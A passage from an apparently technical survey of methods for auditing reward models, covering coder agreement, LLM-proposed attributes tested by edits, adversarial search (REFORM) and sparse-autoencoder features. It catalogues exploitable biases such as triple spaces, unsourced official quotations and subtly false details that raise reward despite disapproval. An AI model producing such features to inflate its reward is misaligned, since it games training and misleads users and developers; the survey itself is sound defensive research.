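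The alphas in the table also show only whether coders chose the same group of codes for a passage, not whether they chose the same code within that group. Díaz and colleagues calculated agreement within each group as well, and in one group it fell from 0.81 to 0.72 while the overall figure rose from 0.56 to 0.80. An auditor who reports a separate bias strength for "unsupported appeal to authority" needs to know how well coders agree on that attribute, not just whether they agree that an answer contains "some kind of credibility problem".

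Published studies often leave out the details readers need to judge such figures. Díaz and colleagues reviewed 49 software engineering studies that used grounded theory, or parts of it, and measured agreement. Only eight explicitly reported which data the measurement covered, and only five gave a minimum acceptable value. Almost none described the coding process in enough detail to show who had written the codes or how the coders had resolved disagreements.

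### When the list is finished

Nickerson and colleagues give conditions for ending this kind of loop. They define a taxonomy as a set of dimensions in which every object has exactly one characteristic on each dimension. Attributes for reward models fit this definition if each attribute is its own dimension, with "present" and "absent" as the two characteristics. A single dimension called "type of bias" would not work, because an answer can be both long and flattering. The eight further objective conditions translate as follows.

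| Nickerson and colleagues' condition | Meaning for an attribute list |
|---|---|
| The researchers have examined all objects or a representative sample | Coders have read a representative sample of answers |
| They merged or split no objects in the last round | The unit of coding stayed the same |
| Every characteristic has at least one object | Each attribute is present in some answers and absent from others |
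| They added no dimensions or characteristics in the last round | The last batch produced no new attributes |
| They merged or split no dimensions or characteristics in the last round | The last batch did not force coders to combine or divide attributes |
| No dimension repeats another | No two entries describe the same attribute |
| No characteristic repeats another in its dimension | "Present" and "absent" do not overlap |
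| No combination of characteristics repeats another | Met automatically if the two conditions above hold |

Díaz and colleagues' last round would not have met these conditions. Its coders added nine codes to the 29 they had started with, yet agreed that new material was no longer adding to their theory. That may be a reasonable basis for finishing a theory, which can stay the same while its details grow, but it would be a poor reason to close an attribute list, because any of the nine new codes could describe something the reward model rewards.

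The requirement that every characteristic have an object causes a different problem for attributes like triple spaces between words, which none of Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy's natural answers had. Under a strict reading, the auditor would have to delete such an attribute or find a natural answer that had it. It seems better to keep the attribute and record that it has appeared only in edited text.

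Nickerson and colleagues add five conditions that call for judgement. The taxonomy should be concise, robust (detailed enough to tell the objects apart), comprehensive, easy to extend, and useful for explaining the objects as well as describing them. For conciseness, they suggest five to nine dimensions as a possible limit, so that people can keep the whole scheme in mind. An audit has little reason to accept that limit, because coders can divide up a list of forty attributes and work through a few at a time. However, a long list takes more work to code, and its entries are more likely to overlap.

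Meeting all the conditions wouldn't show that the list is complete, because the conditions concern only the answers the coders read and the features they noticed.

### Whether agreement is a sign of quality

Many qualitative researchers would object to the agreement checks in this procedure. The best-known objection is in Braun and Clarke's *One size fits all?*, which distinguishes three families of thematic analysis, the search for patterns of meaning across a set of texts. In coding reliability approaches, several coders apply a codebook and measure how often they agree. Codebook approaches also use a structured list, but usually don't treat agreement as a test of quality. Reflexive analysis, Braun and Clarke's own approach, uses no codebook. The researcher develops themes through repeated reading and interpretation, and working in a team is neither necessary nor even desirable.

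Braun and Clarke hold that meaning depends on context and that the researcher's perspective helps produce the analysis. On this view, two careful readers with different backgrounds should be expected to see different things in an interview, and their disagreement doesn't mean that either has made a mistake. If they train themselves to agree, they may lose what each could have contributed. Braun and Clarke call demonstrations of coding reliability "illogical, incoherent and ultimately meaningless" within this approach. They also reject the common phrase that themes "emerged" from the data, which implies that the themes were already there for anyone to find.

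There is some evidence that agreement checks can distort coding. Díaz and colleagues describe a team led by Olson whose members felt so constrained by the agreement measure that their coding lost meaning. They had come to care more about matching one another than about coding well. The team kept the measure but began using it to find where they disagreed, instead of trying to reach a set score.

An audit could go wrong in the same way if the auditor deletes every attribute below some level of agreement. Coders will agree about bullet points almost every time and about condescension much less often, so the list will drift towards formatting, whatever the reward model responds to. When agreement on an attribute is low, the auditor should first improve its definition. If that fails, the auditor can still report the attribute as one that people cannot yet code consistently.

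Braun and Clarke also distinguish codes, which capture a single observation, from themes, which join several observations around a central idea. "Unsupported appeal to authority", "possibly invented source" and "precise figure without a source" are codes. A reflexive reader might see that all three make an answer look better researched than it is. Two coders probably could not apply that theme consistently, but it would suggest other things to test, such as a false claim to have checked a database.

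An interview study can stand as one researcher's interpretation, but an audit needs coders to agree on which answers have each attribute, because the number it reports for that attribute depends on their labels. If Ana's labels show that appeals to authority add 0.4 points and Ben's show that they add nothing, a developer cannot tell whether the reward model needs fixing. Other people also have to apply the same definition to the next reward model, or the two audits will not be comparable.

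This reply is compatible with much of Braun and Clarke's argument. They want different kinds of qualitative work judged on their own terms, and they object to using agreement as a universal standard. McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019), in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, likewise say that how, and even whether, to establish reliability is often debated. *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research* (2020) acknowledges the controversy but argues that the checks can make coding more systematic and easier to communicate, both of which matter in an audit. It is sensible to let readers differ during open coding, when the aim is to find candidate attributes, and to ask for agreement once they have a written codebook entry to apply.

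The agreement also has to extend beyond the people who wrote the codebook. *Inter-coder agreement in qualitative coding* separates internal reliability, which covers only the people who created and revised the codebook, from external reliability. It argues that statistics are inappropriate when a team seeks only internal reliability, because they risk creating an "illusion of rigor". Ana and Ben's agreement is internal, since they may be relying on things they said in meetings and never wrote down. The coders in both software engineering cases also belonged to the research teams, although González-Prieto and colleagues kept the codebook's author out of the coding. A better test for an audit is to have someone who didn't help write the codebook apply the finished version to a fresh set of answers, and to answer none of their questions until the coding is done.

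## Attributes proposed by a language model and tested against the reward

Ana and Ben would each spend about ten hours coding 200 answers, and the attributes they listed would still need to be tested on a reward model. A language model can read the same answers and their scores in minutes and suggest what the high-scoring ones have in common. Many of its suggestions will be wrong, but a program can easily test each one by editing a few dozen answers to add the proposed attribute, scoring them again, and dropping the proposal if the reward doesn't rise.

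Each test takes little effort, so an auditor can try far more attributes than a team of human coders could, including ones that sound silly. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy tested about 320 attributes on each of 20 topics, about 6,400 in all, and took 17 to a final test. One was triple spacing between words, which a coder could not have found by reading natural answers.

### An earlier version for preference labels

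*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) proposes and tests principles to explain preference labels rather than rewards. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model judges answers by it. The inverse method starts from the judgements and looks for a short list of principles that would reproduce them.

A language model reads one preference pair at a time and proposes principles that might explain the label, such as "select the more polite output". A program clusters similar principles and keeps one from each cluster. A language model then decides which answer in each pair better fits each principle. The program drops principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs or don't help to reproduce the labels. It ranks the rest by the number of pairs where the principle agrees with the label minus the number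 where it disagrees.

The researchers looked for biases by generating 400 principles from 1,000 pairs, picking out the suspicious ones by hand, and testing those on about 13,000 pairs from three datasets. A preference for numbered lists matched the label in 62% to 73% of the pairs where it applied, a range that includes the 65.5% Bharadwaj and colleagues found for lists in the Skywork data. A preference for overly long answers matched the label in only 52% to 58%.

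The tests mattered more than any other step. Without testing and filtering, a language model using the resulting principles reproduced the labels less well in all four experiments, and it did no better than chance where the labels contradicted its usual preferences.

Findeis and colleagues warn that their principles only correlate with the labels, and that different lists of principles may fit the same labels equally well. An auditor could apply the method to a reward model by treating the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one, but the resulting principles would still only correlate with the model's preferences.

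### From scored answers to candidates

Wang and colleagues instead edited answers and measured the change in reward. They audited the Skywork V2 release in the earlier table one topic at a time, because a reward model's preferences can depend on the question. In a preliminary check, adding a list changed the reward by 0.02 points on a broad mix of prompts but raised it by 2.30 on requests for how-to guides.

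The researchers wrote the 20 topics by hand, including Python debugging, dream interpretation and workplace emails. Language models wrote the questions for each topic, six open models answered them, and the reward model scored the answers. Another language model, the proposer, then received several answers to one question, sorted by score, and suggested attributes that might explain the order.

The instructions did not mention reward models or bias, because the researchers worried that the proposer would otherwise repeat biases described in its training data. They also reversed the scores shown to the proposer, so that it looked for faults in the answers the reward model had scored highest. A language model grouped similar proposals and kept one from each group, which gave a starting population of up to 64.

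### Selecting and varying the candidates

For each candidate, a language model makes the smallest edit that adds the attribute to an answer. The original answer serves as the version without the attribute, which saves a second edit. This works well for rare attributes, such as triple spaces, but less well for common ones. For example, a third of the original answers about conspiracy theories already praised the user's vigilance as responsible scepticism. Adding this praise to those answers changes little, so the measured effect is probably too small.

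The reward model scores both versions, and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chooses between them. Calls to the judge are the main expense, so the program tests the reward first and drops some candidates before calling the judge.

A useful candidate should have a high bias strength and a low approval rate from the judge. Suppose candidate A raises the reward by 0.9 points and the judge prefers it in 22% of pairs, while candidate B raises the reward by 0.4 points and the judge prefers it in 3%. Neither is better on both measures, so both are worth keeping. Candidate C raises the reward by 0.3 points and the judge prefers it in 30% of pairs, so A beats it on both. Candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures form the Pareto frontier, and the program keeps the 16 closest to it.

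The program then gives a language model each surviving attribute and its ancestors' scores, and the model writes four variations on it. The program tests the variations and their parents on a new sample of questions, then repeats the cycle. Four rounds, each producing four variations on 16 survivors, add 256 attributes to the original 64, for a total of 320.

### Validation on new questions

The search keeps about ten candidate attributes per topic, some of them only by luck. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the candidates on questions that the search had not used. They used edits by three models from different companies (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast), so that the way one model edits is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the attribute.

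They applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. With ten candidates, an uncorrected p-value has to be below 0.005 to pass at the 5% level. The correction is stricter than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and will miss more real effects, which the researchers accepted to avoid false ones. They then manually removed duplicates and candidates they didn't think people would find undesirable.

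The 17 remaining attributes went through a final test on a third set of questions. To pass, an attribute had to show a significant effect with at least two of the three editors. The researchers took the second-smallest of the three p-values, doubled it, multiplied it by 17, and required the result to be below 0.01. The second-smallest p-value therefore had to be below about 0.0003. They ran this test once for the reward and once for the judge.

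### Ten that held, two of them weakly

The 17 candidates came from seven of the 20 topics, and ten of them passed both tests. The table shows seven of the 17 candidates, with the range across the three editors.

| Attribute | Topic | Change in reward | Judge prefers it | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation from a named official, with no citation | Made-up events | +1.10 to +1.29 | 8–18% | Yes |
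| Short explanations in brackets | The model's consciousness | +1.47 to +2.16 | 26–39% | Yes |
| Claim to learn continuously | The model's consciousness | +0.57 to +0.95 | 11–12% | Yes |
| Triple spaces between words | Politics | +1.00 to +1.27 | 2% | Yes |
| Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | +2.46 to +3.20 | 17–26% | Yes |
| Ending with "Hope this helps!" | Python debugging | +0.88 to +0.96 | 50% | No |
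| Long paragraphs instead of short, punchy lines | TikTok ideas | +0.27 to +6.37 | 18–33% | No |

"Hope this helps!" failed only because the judge showed no preference for or against it. The reward model clearly scored responses higher when they included the phrase, so an auditor who wants to know everything a reward model rewards should keep it on the list. The long paragraphs failed because their effect depended heavily on the editor, which suggests that at least one editor changed more than the paragraphs.

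Eight of the ten attributes that passed have good evidence, but the evidence for the other two is weaker than the overall result implies. These two are encouraging conspiracy believers to document their observations and describing the mistakes that get people caught doing something unethical. With GPT-5 mini's edits, the reward rose and the judge disapproved, as the definition of a bias requires. With Claude Haiku's edits, the reward rose but the judge slightly preferred the edited answers (55% and 57%). With Grok's edits, the judge disapproved but the reward hardly moved (−0.17 and +0.12). Both attributes passed because the reward rose with two editors and the judge disapproved with two, but only GPT-5 mini's edits produced both results.

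### How the search reached triple spaces

The triple-space attribute began with a typing error in one of the sampled answers about politics. The table shows its four generations, with the scores from each round.

| Generation | Attribute | Change in reward | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original proposal | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| First variation | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
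| Second variation | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| Third variation | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The reward model penalised the first two attributes. They stayed in the search because the judge rated them so low that few candidates were rated lower. A search that kept only attributes with positive rewards would have stopped at the typing errors. The discovery also depended on luck, since a different sample of answers might have had no typing error to start from.

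Wang and colleagues then tested triple spaces on all 20 topics. The reward clearly rose on 11, clearly fell on seven, and did not clearly change on two. The effects ranged from +2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails. The average across the 20 topics was about +0.07, so an audit that mixed the topics equally would have found almost no effect. The name "triple spaces" is accurate, but a developer also needs to know on which topics triple spaces raise the reward.

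The description of the quotation attribute, by contrast, was too narrow. Quotations from named officials were a special case of subtly false detail, which the researchers tested next and found raised the reward about twice as much. The language model's proposal was a useful clue, but the researchers wrote the broader attribute by hand. They did so before looking at the final test results, and they told the editors not to change whether an answer refused the request. An auditor who copied the search's output into an attribute list would have recorded the quotations and missed the larger effect.

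### Planted biases and repeated rounds

To find out what the search might miss, Wang and colleagues planted biases and checked whether the proposer named them. They used three attributes that pattern matching can detect: opening with a word like "Sure", section headings, and lists. They added a fixed bonus to the reward of every answer with the planted attribute, and subtracted the same amount from that answer's score in a second copy of the reward model, which stood in for the judge. They added random noise to both scores to represent everything else that affects a reward.

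The proposer could name the "Sure" opening even when the bonus was tiny compared with the noise. The researchers point out that it may not have relied only on the scores. All three planted attributes are well-known features of chatbot answers, and a language model might suggest them for almost any sample. A harder test would reward something arbitrary, such as mentioning a colour.

The proposer did best when many answers had the attribute and many lacked it. It can't identify an attribute that is absent from its sample, so finding rare attributes depends on the later variations, which this test did not cover. Each setting also had only ten trials. Eight successes in ten would give a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 94%.

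The researchers conclude that they probably haven't missed any obvious and pervasive bias. That seems fair for attributes as familiar as lists and headings, but the test gives little reason to think they would have found biases involving unfamiliar ones. They also say that finding nothing in 13 topics suggests the search was not exhaustive.

They make a separate claim that repeated rounds work better than proposing everything at once. They compared five rounds of testing with four variations per survivor, three rounds with eight, and a single round, each with 320 attributes. To score a run, they added up the bias strengths of the attributes that passed validation, with a discount for similarity:

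score = sum of [ bias strength × (1 − similarity to the closest stronger attribute) ]

Two attributes with strengths of 2.0 and 1.5 and a similarity of 0.8 score 2.0 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 2.3, so rewording the same finding adds little to the score. Searches with five rounds did best and those with one round did worst. However, the researchers ran each version only once, and only six topics produced attributes to compare. The longer searches also retested the attributes they kept on new questions in each round, so better measurement may explain part of their advantage. The history of the triple spaces illustrates how variations can help, but it doesn't show how often they do.

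### Training a model to propose better attributes

Wang and colleagues' search discards failed proposals, but *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses them as training data. It first trains a small language model to imitate GPT-4o's explanations of why a reward model scored one answer above another. The small model then proposes attributes for about 4,000 more pairs of answers. To test each proposal, an editor adds the attribute to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise the reward, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower the reward. Further training makes the small model more likely to produce the kinds of proposals that passed.

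One proposal was that the reward model gave higher rewards to answers that responded directly before giving context. For the question "Why can cattle fly?", adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a muddled answer raised its reward from 0.30 to 3.03. The added sentence also corrected the answer, so directness may not explain the whole increase. Moving the direct reply to the end of a better answer lowered its reward from 7.06 to 5.75.

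After the further training, 38% to 48% of proposals passed in both directions, depending on the reward model and the small model. The pass rate was 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without special training, and 19% to 23% for a method that chose from a fixed list of attributes. The test counts any change in the right direction, however small. If edits moved the reward up or down at random, about a quarter of proposals would pass, so a single pass is weak evidence for an attribute.

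He and colleagues then looked for biases in 50 pairs scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B. They kept a proposal if it passed in both directions and the reward model had disagreed with the human label on that pair. GPT-5.5 combined the survivors into six attributes:

- padding that adds length but little content
- polished, prestigious wording
- repeating the user's own context back to them
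- extending the answer to neighbouring topics
- more assertive wording, such as "you should expect" instead of "you can expect"
- precise statements of uncertainty, such as "80–90% confidence"

He and colleagues describe their method as free of predefined attributes, but their published prompt for explanations gives examples of possible shortcuts, including unnecessary length, prestige language and confidence. Three of the six attributes closely match those examples. The attributes "repeated context" and "precise uncertainty" are better evidence that the method can find attributes its makers had not thought of.

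To test whether such attributes were useful, the researchers added them to rejected answers and trained the reward models to keep preferring the better answer. They repeated the process for two other reward models, using attributes found for each. For comparison, they trained each model on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The figures below are scores on two benchmarks for reward model biases.

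| Reward model | Benchmark | Original | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork V2 (1.7B) | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork V2 (1.7B) | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

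Ordinary data accounts for most of the improvement on RewardHackBench. The targeted data made a larger difference on JudgeBiasBench, except for the Skywork model, which hardly benefited. Scores on a general benchmark stayed within two points of the originals. The comparison shows that targeted examples can help, but not that an auditor needed a language model to discover the attributes. Testing that would have required a comparison with examples based on an existing list, such as Bharadwaj and colleagues' five features.

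### Finding failures without naming them

A developer who only wants to repair a reward model may not need an attribute list. REFORM, the method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), searches directly for answers that the reward model scores wrongly.

The program starts with a language model trained to write good answers. At each step, it takes the most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) and chooses one that keeps the reward low without making the text incoherent. The result should be a good answer with a bad score. To produce bad answers with good scores, the program starts with a language model trained on reversed preferences and chooses tokens that keep the reward high.

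An edited answer counts as a failure if it reverses the original ranking, for example if an edited good answer scores below the bad one in its pair. The researchers searched for failures only in the 5% of training pairs that the reward model had learned best, added those failures to the training data with correct labels, and retrained the model. In the 2026 version of the paper, Pathmanathan and Huang report that robustness improved by 35% to 45% on average. Accuracy on unedited pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other.

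REFORM outputs answers that the reward model scores wrongly. Pathmanathan and Huang say that it finds examples of failures but not the reasons for them, which would require a further analysis of attributes. Without that analysis, a developer can't tell whether a thousand failures come from one bias or fifty, or check the next reward model for the same fault. REFORM would combine well with a language model that proposes attributes, because its failures would give the proposer examples of behaviour that ordinary samples rarely contain.

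### The judge's idea of undesirable

The most serious objection to Wang and colleagues' search is that it uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of people to judge what is undesirable. The researchers expected the choice of judge to matter little because the biases they found seemed plainly bad. They printed three randomly chosen pairs for each of five attributes so that readers could check.

Some of those pairs are easy to judge. For example, readers don't want triple spaces in an answer about a senator. Others are debatable. In one, the user asks for confirmation that contrails are part of a plot. The original answer only declines to help, and the edited version adds that the user could see a mental health professional if the subject is distressing. Some readers would find that suggestion condescending, but others would find it kinder than a bare refusal.

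The researchers' manual check could remove attributes that the judge disliked but people wouldn't mind. It could not restore attributes that people would dislike but the judge had approved of, because the search had already dropped them. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, language-model judges chose sycophantic answers far more often than people did, so a search that relies on such a judge would probably discard sycophancy early.

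He and colleagues avoid a judge at this step by requiring the reward model to disagree with an existing preference label. But a label applies to the whole answer, so an annotator may have rejected a polished answer only because it was wrong. The labels also may not all come from people, since UltraFeedback, their main dataset, consists of AI feedback.

An auditor could afford human votes on the final candidates. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three votes on each of 100 pairs for each feature. At that rate, all 17 attributes would need 5,100 votes. The auditor would also need human votes on a sample of the attributes that raised the reward and that the judge liked, to recover any that the judge wrongly discarded.

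## Attributes learned statistically from preference data

A language model that proposes attributes has to start with words, so it tends to suggest attributes that already have names. The planted biases that Wang and colleagues' proposer found were lists, headings and openings like "Sure". A statistical method starts with thousands of preference pairs, finds the ways in which the two answers differ most consistently, and names them afterwards.

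Working in this order keeps differences that nobody would have thought to mention. It also uses the whole dataset at once, so it can detect a difference too slight to notice in any one pair.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, show how much naming the attributes first can leave out. They asked a language model for reasons to choose either of two options, condensed the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, and measured how much of the variation between options those dimensions captured. The dimensions captured about 14% to 17% of the variation for moral dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% for answers written by language models, about a seventh of what the best possible 15 dimensions would have captured.

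Wojtowicz and colleagues have a good reason for wanting to name the dimensions first. A student who chooses Brown over Penn State probably likes the small classes, and a language model won't attribute the choice to Brown coming earlier in the alphabet. In their experiments, limiting a model to the named dimensions helped it predict people's choices about dilemmas and films. But a reward model might respond to something as irrelevant as alphabetical order, as the triple spaces showed, so an audit shouldn't rule out unreasonable explanations.

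### From two answers to a named feature

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents the fullest version of the differences-first approach, designed to describe preference datasets. The method first converts each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's, which removes much of what the two answers have in common, such as their topic.

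A sparse autoencoder then learns 32 directions, v₁ to v₃₂, and rebuilds each difference from about four of them:

embedding of A − embedding of B ≈ z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z₃₂v₃₂, with about four of the z values not zero

Training adjusts the directions to make the match as close as possible. It doesn't use the preference labels at all.

Suppose a user asks about a weekend in Lisbon. Answer A is a bulleted list of cheap cafés, and answer B is a paragraph about a spa hotel. The autoencoder might give the pair +2.0 on a feature for lists and −1.5 on a feature for luxury. The sign shows which answer has more of the feature. Most sparse autoencoders allow only positive values, but Movva and colleagues found that a network with this restriction learned many concepts twice, once for each answer.

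To name a feature, the researchers show GPT-5 five pairs of answers for which the feature's value is very high and ask what distinguishes the answers. They repeat this with different samples to get five candidate descriptions. For each description, GPT-5 mini reads 300 other pairs in which the feature is active. Using only the description, it marks each pair +1 if answer A fits better, −1 if B does, and 0 if neither does. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values. The researchers keep the description with the highest fidelity, but drop the feature if that correlation isn't statistically significant.

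Across seven datasets, an average of 19.6 of the 32 features passed. Principal component analysis finds the directions that capture the most variation, but these are evidently harder to describe, since only 4.9 of 32 passed when it replaced the autoencoder.

The fidelity test is easy to pass. Average fidelity was 0.33, and with 300 pairs a description can pass at about 0.18, where it accounts for roughly 3% of the variation in the feature. A name that passes is related to the feature but may still describe it poorly. The feature may mix several things, the description may miss what the feature captures, or GPT-5 mini may mark the pairs badly. Movva and colleagues treat descriptions as a starting point and recommend reading pairs with a range of values. An auditor should also report each attribute's fidelity next to its name.

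The number of features is partly a choice. On one dataset, 32 features gave 24 distinct, well-described attributes, and 128 features gave 72. Across the datasets, the larger networks produced a higher share of duplicates and did not predict people's choices any better.

### Reading one coefficient

The last step uses the labels. For each feature, Movva and colleagues fit a logistic regression:

probability that the annotator chooses A = σ( α + βz + γℓ )

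Here z is the feature's value for the pair, ℓ is the difference in word count, and both are measured in standard deviations. If ℓ stays the same, raising z by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of choosing A by exp(β).

In the Community Alignment dataset, the feature for narrative prose instead of a list has a β of −0.37. An increase of one standard deviation therefore multiplies the odds of winning by exp(−0.37), or 0.69, which would lower an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 41%. This understates the effect of choosing prose over a list, because the feature is zero in 84% of pairs, which makes one standard deviation much smaller than the usual gap between a list and a paragraph. The researchers therefore also report answer A's win rate when it has more of the feature than answer B, minus its win rate when it has less. For prose the difference is −48 percentage points, so prose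 beats a list about 26% of the time and loses about 74%.

Controlling for length separates the effect of features like "gives a detailed explanation" from the effect of extra words. It also removes length from the learned attributes, so an auditor has to add it back separately.

### What varies and what people choose

Movva and colleagues separate measurable preferences from expressed ones. A preference for a feature is measurable only if the feature varies between the paired answers. It is expressed if the feature also predicts which answer people choose. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 21 language models, the answers in 12% of pairs differ in whether they present both sides of an argument. This difference has about zero effect on win rate, so the preference is measurable but not expressed.

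PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the source of the answers matters. Both projects asked people to start conversations about values. PRISM collected answers from 21 models, using a setting that makes wording more random. Community Alignment had one model write four answers that reflected "diverse values".

The features learned from PRISM are largely about whether and how an answer engages with a question, such as declining to give an opinion, mentioning being an AI, or answering only "yes". Those learned from Community Alignment are more about content, such as luxury, technology, sustainability and community ties. An auditor who learned attributes from only one of these datasets would miss those found only in the other, such as refusals or sustainability.

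The two projects also had different participants and questions, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, no method that compares answers can find a feature on which they never differ, whether a person, a language model or an autoencoder does the comparing. An auditor should therefore take answers from several models, prompt some of them for variety, and look at the measurable features before scoring anything.

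The sustainability feature also shows how a feature's name can mislead. Answers that mentioned sustainability did far worse in Community Alignment (−34 points), although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The answer pairs suggest that people may have disliked irrelevant mentions rather than the subject itself. For example, when one user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand to be eco-friendly. The embeddings leave out the user's question, so the feature can't distinguish relevant mentions from irrelevant ones. A reward model trained on these pairs might penalise both, which an auditor could check by editing mentions of sustainability in answers to questions where it matters.

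### How well the features hold up

Movva and colleagues tested how well the features predict people's choices, compared with a reward model fine-tuned on the same data. They measured accuracy by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

| Dataset | Named features | Features that predict the choice | AUC from features | AUC of reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 22 | 7 | 0.700 | 0.716 |
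| Community Alignment | 31 | 29 | 0.687 | 0.769 |
| HH-RLHF | 24 | 15 | 0.587 | 0.789 |
| PRISM | 23 | 13 | 0.671 | 0.722 |
| Reddit | 25 | 12 | 0.717 | 0.833 |
| Average | 25 | 15.2 | 0.672 | 0.766 |

On average, the features achieve 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, even though only about four are active per pair. The share ranges from 93% on Chatbot Arena to 30% on HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations about helpfulness and harm. On HH-RLHF, even the full embeddings reach only 0.647, so most of the loss occurs before the autoencoder is applied, and adding more features wouldn't recover it.

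The second test used explanations that Community Alignment's annotators wrote for their choices. A language model judged whether each of 5,000 explanations mentioned any of the pair's four active features. It found a match for 60.4% of them, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. The difference is large, but the high rate for inactive features suggests that some feature descriptions are broad enough to match almost anything. The matching also ignored direction, so praise for a sustainable restaurant would match "does not discuss sustainability".

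Three outside machine learning researchers rated the descriptions of 47 features that predicted choices. They found all 47 clear and 41 helpful for understanding what people prefer. These ratings cover only the wording, so a description rated clear and helpful can still be wrong about its feature.

Changing the training data gives better evidence that a feature matters. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points, and many of the refused requests were for sexual or harmful material. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest values of this feature and trained a reward model on the relabeled data. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), and other scores did not change significantly.

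They also compared their features with principles from Inverse Constitutional AI, the method that asks a language model to explain individual labels. Of the top 50 from each method, 43 features predicted choices, compared with 28 principles. The principles missed the preferences for Markdown and for unsafe answers on Chatbot Arena. They tended to be broader, but many still added information when the researchers combined the two lists, so an auditor could reasonably use both.

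### Putting the reward model in the annotator's place

All these results describe datasets. To audit a reward model, the auditor scores both answers in each pair with it and replaces the human label with the model's choice. The features and their names can stay the same. Predicting the gap between the two rewards would be better still, because the model's choice is the same whether the gap is 0.01 or 5.

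Running the regression once with human labels and once with the reward model's choices would show where the two differ. If β for a formal tone is 0.05 for people and 0.40 for the model, the model favours formality far more than people do, so formality is a good candidate for a bias.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, made this substitution for 21 language-model judges, using a fixed list of 87 attributes. They predicted each judge's choices from its verdicts on the separate attributes. The weights fitted on different halves of the data were very similar for any one judge (reliability of 0.91 to 0.99), but the average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.61. This suggests that such a regression can capture something particular to the judge, and there is no obvious reason it wouldn't work for reward models.

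The coefficients would still be correlations, as in any audit of natural answers. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature even if that feature doesn't cause people's choices. The features are therefore useful for predicting what a model might learn in training, but the auditor still needs counterfactual pairs to find out what a particular reward model has learned.

Correctness is a more serious gap. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is right. Two answers that give different dates for the same treaty will probably have almost the same embedding. The method would therefore probably miss subtly false details, which had one of the largest effects that Wang and colleagues found.

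*UNMASK* (2026) ran into a similar problem with a different kind of automatic search. It looked for surface features that separate good from bad answers in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, and found the familiar effects of length and formatting without being given them in advance. On the questions about following precise instructions, none of its 95 candidate features held up. This result doesn't show whether those answers had no such features or had ones the search couldn't express.

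### Sparse features and reward models in 2026

The closest work to an audit with learned features is by Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*. They trained 25 reward models on overlapping parts of PRISM, did the same for Community Alignment, and compared how the models did on each pair with and without it in their training data. The models have memorised a choice if they predict it correctly only after training on it. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder with the same 32 features, about four of them active, to see what the memorised pairs had in common.

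In these PRISM pairs, people had often chosen a very short answer, sometimes a single word. The models seem to predict that the longer answer will win and have to memorise the exceptions. In a separate analysis with a prepared list of features, the strongest predictor in PRISM was which language model had written each answer. An attribute such as "mentions being an AI" could therefore partly be a proxy for a particular model's style.

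Verhoeven and colleagues had trouble reproducing the original features. Many of the features they found were near duplicates, and embeddings from reward models were no easier to interpret. They got usable features only after also training the autoencoder to predict how well the reward models had learned each pair. Even then, the six best-described features for Community Alignment were all about lists or prose. Movva and colleagues had found similar features when they changed the random seed or the embedding model, but they checked this only on HH-RLHF.

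Other researchers apply sparse autoencoders to the reward model's internal vectors. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a new reward model on the resulting features and has GPT-4o describe them. One description covers calculations, programming and mathematical reasoning, which is closer to a topic than to an attribute an editor could add to an answer. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) feeds 16,384 features into a classifier that detects unstable preferences, which doesn't require naming the features.

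To change what a reward model rewards, a developer has to know which feature to change. *SteerRM* (2026) writes pairs of answers that differ in format, finds the features that respond, and suppresses them when the model scores an answer. *BiasReducer* edits the weights w that turn the model's internal vector into a reward. If C is the direction associated with an attribute, the edit is, in essence:

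new w = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

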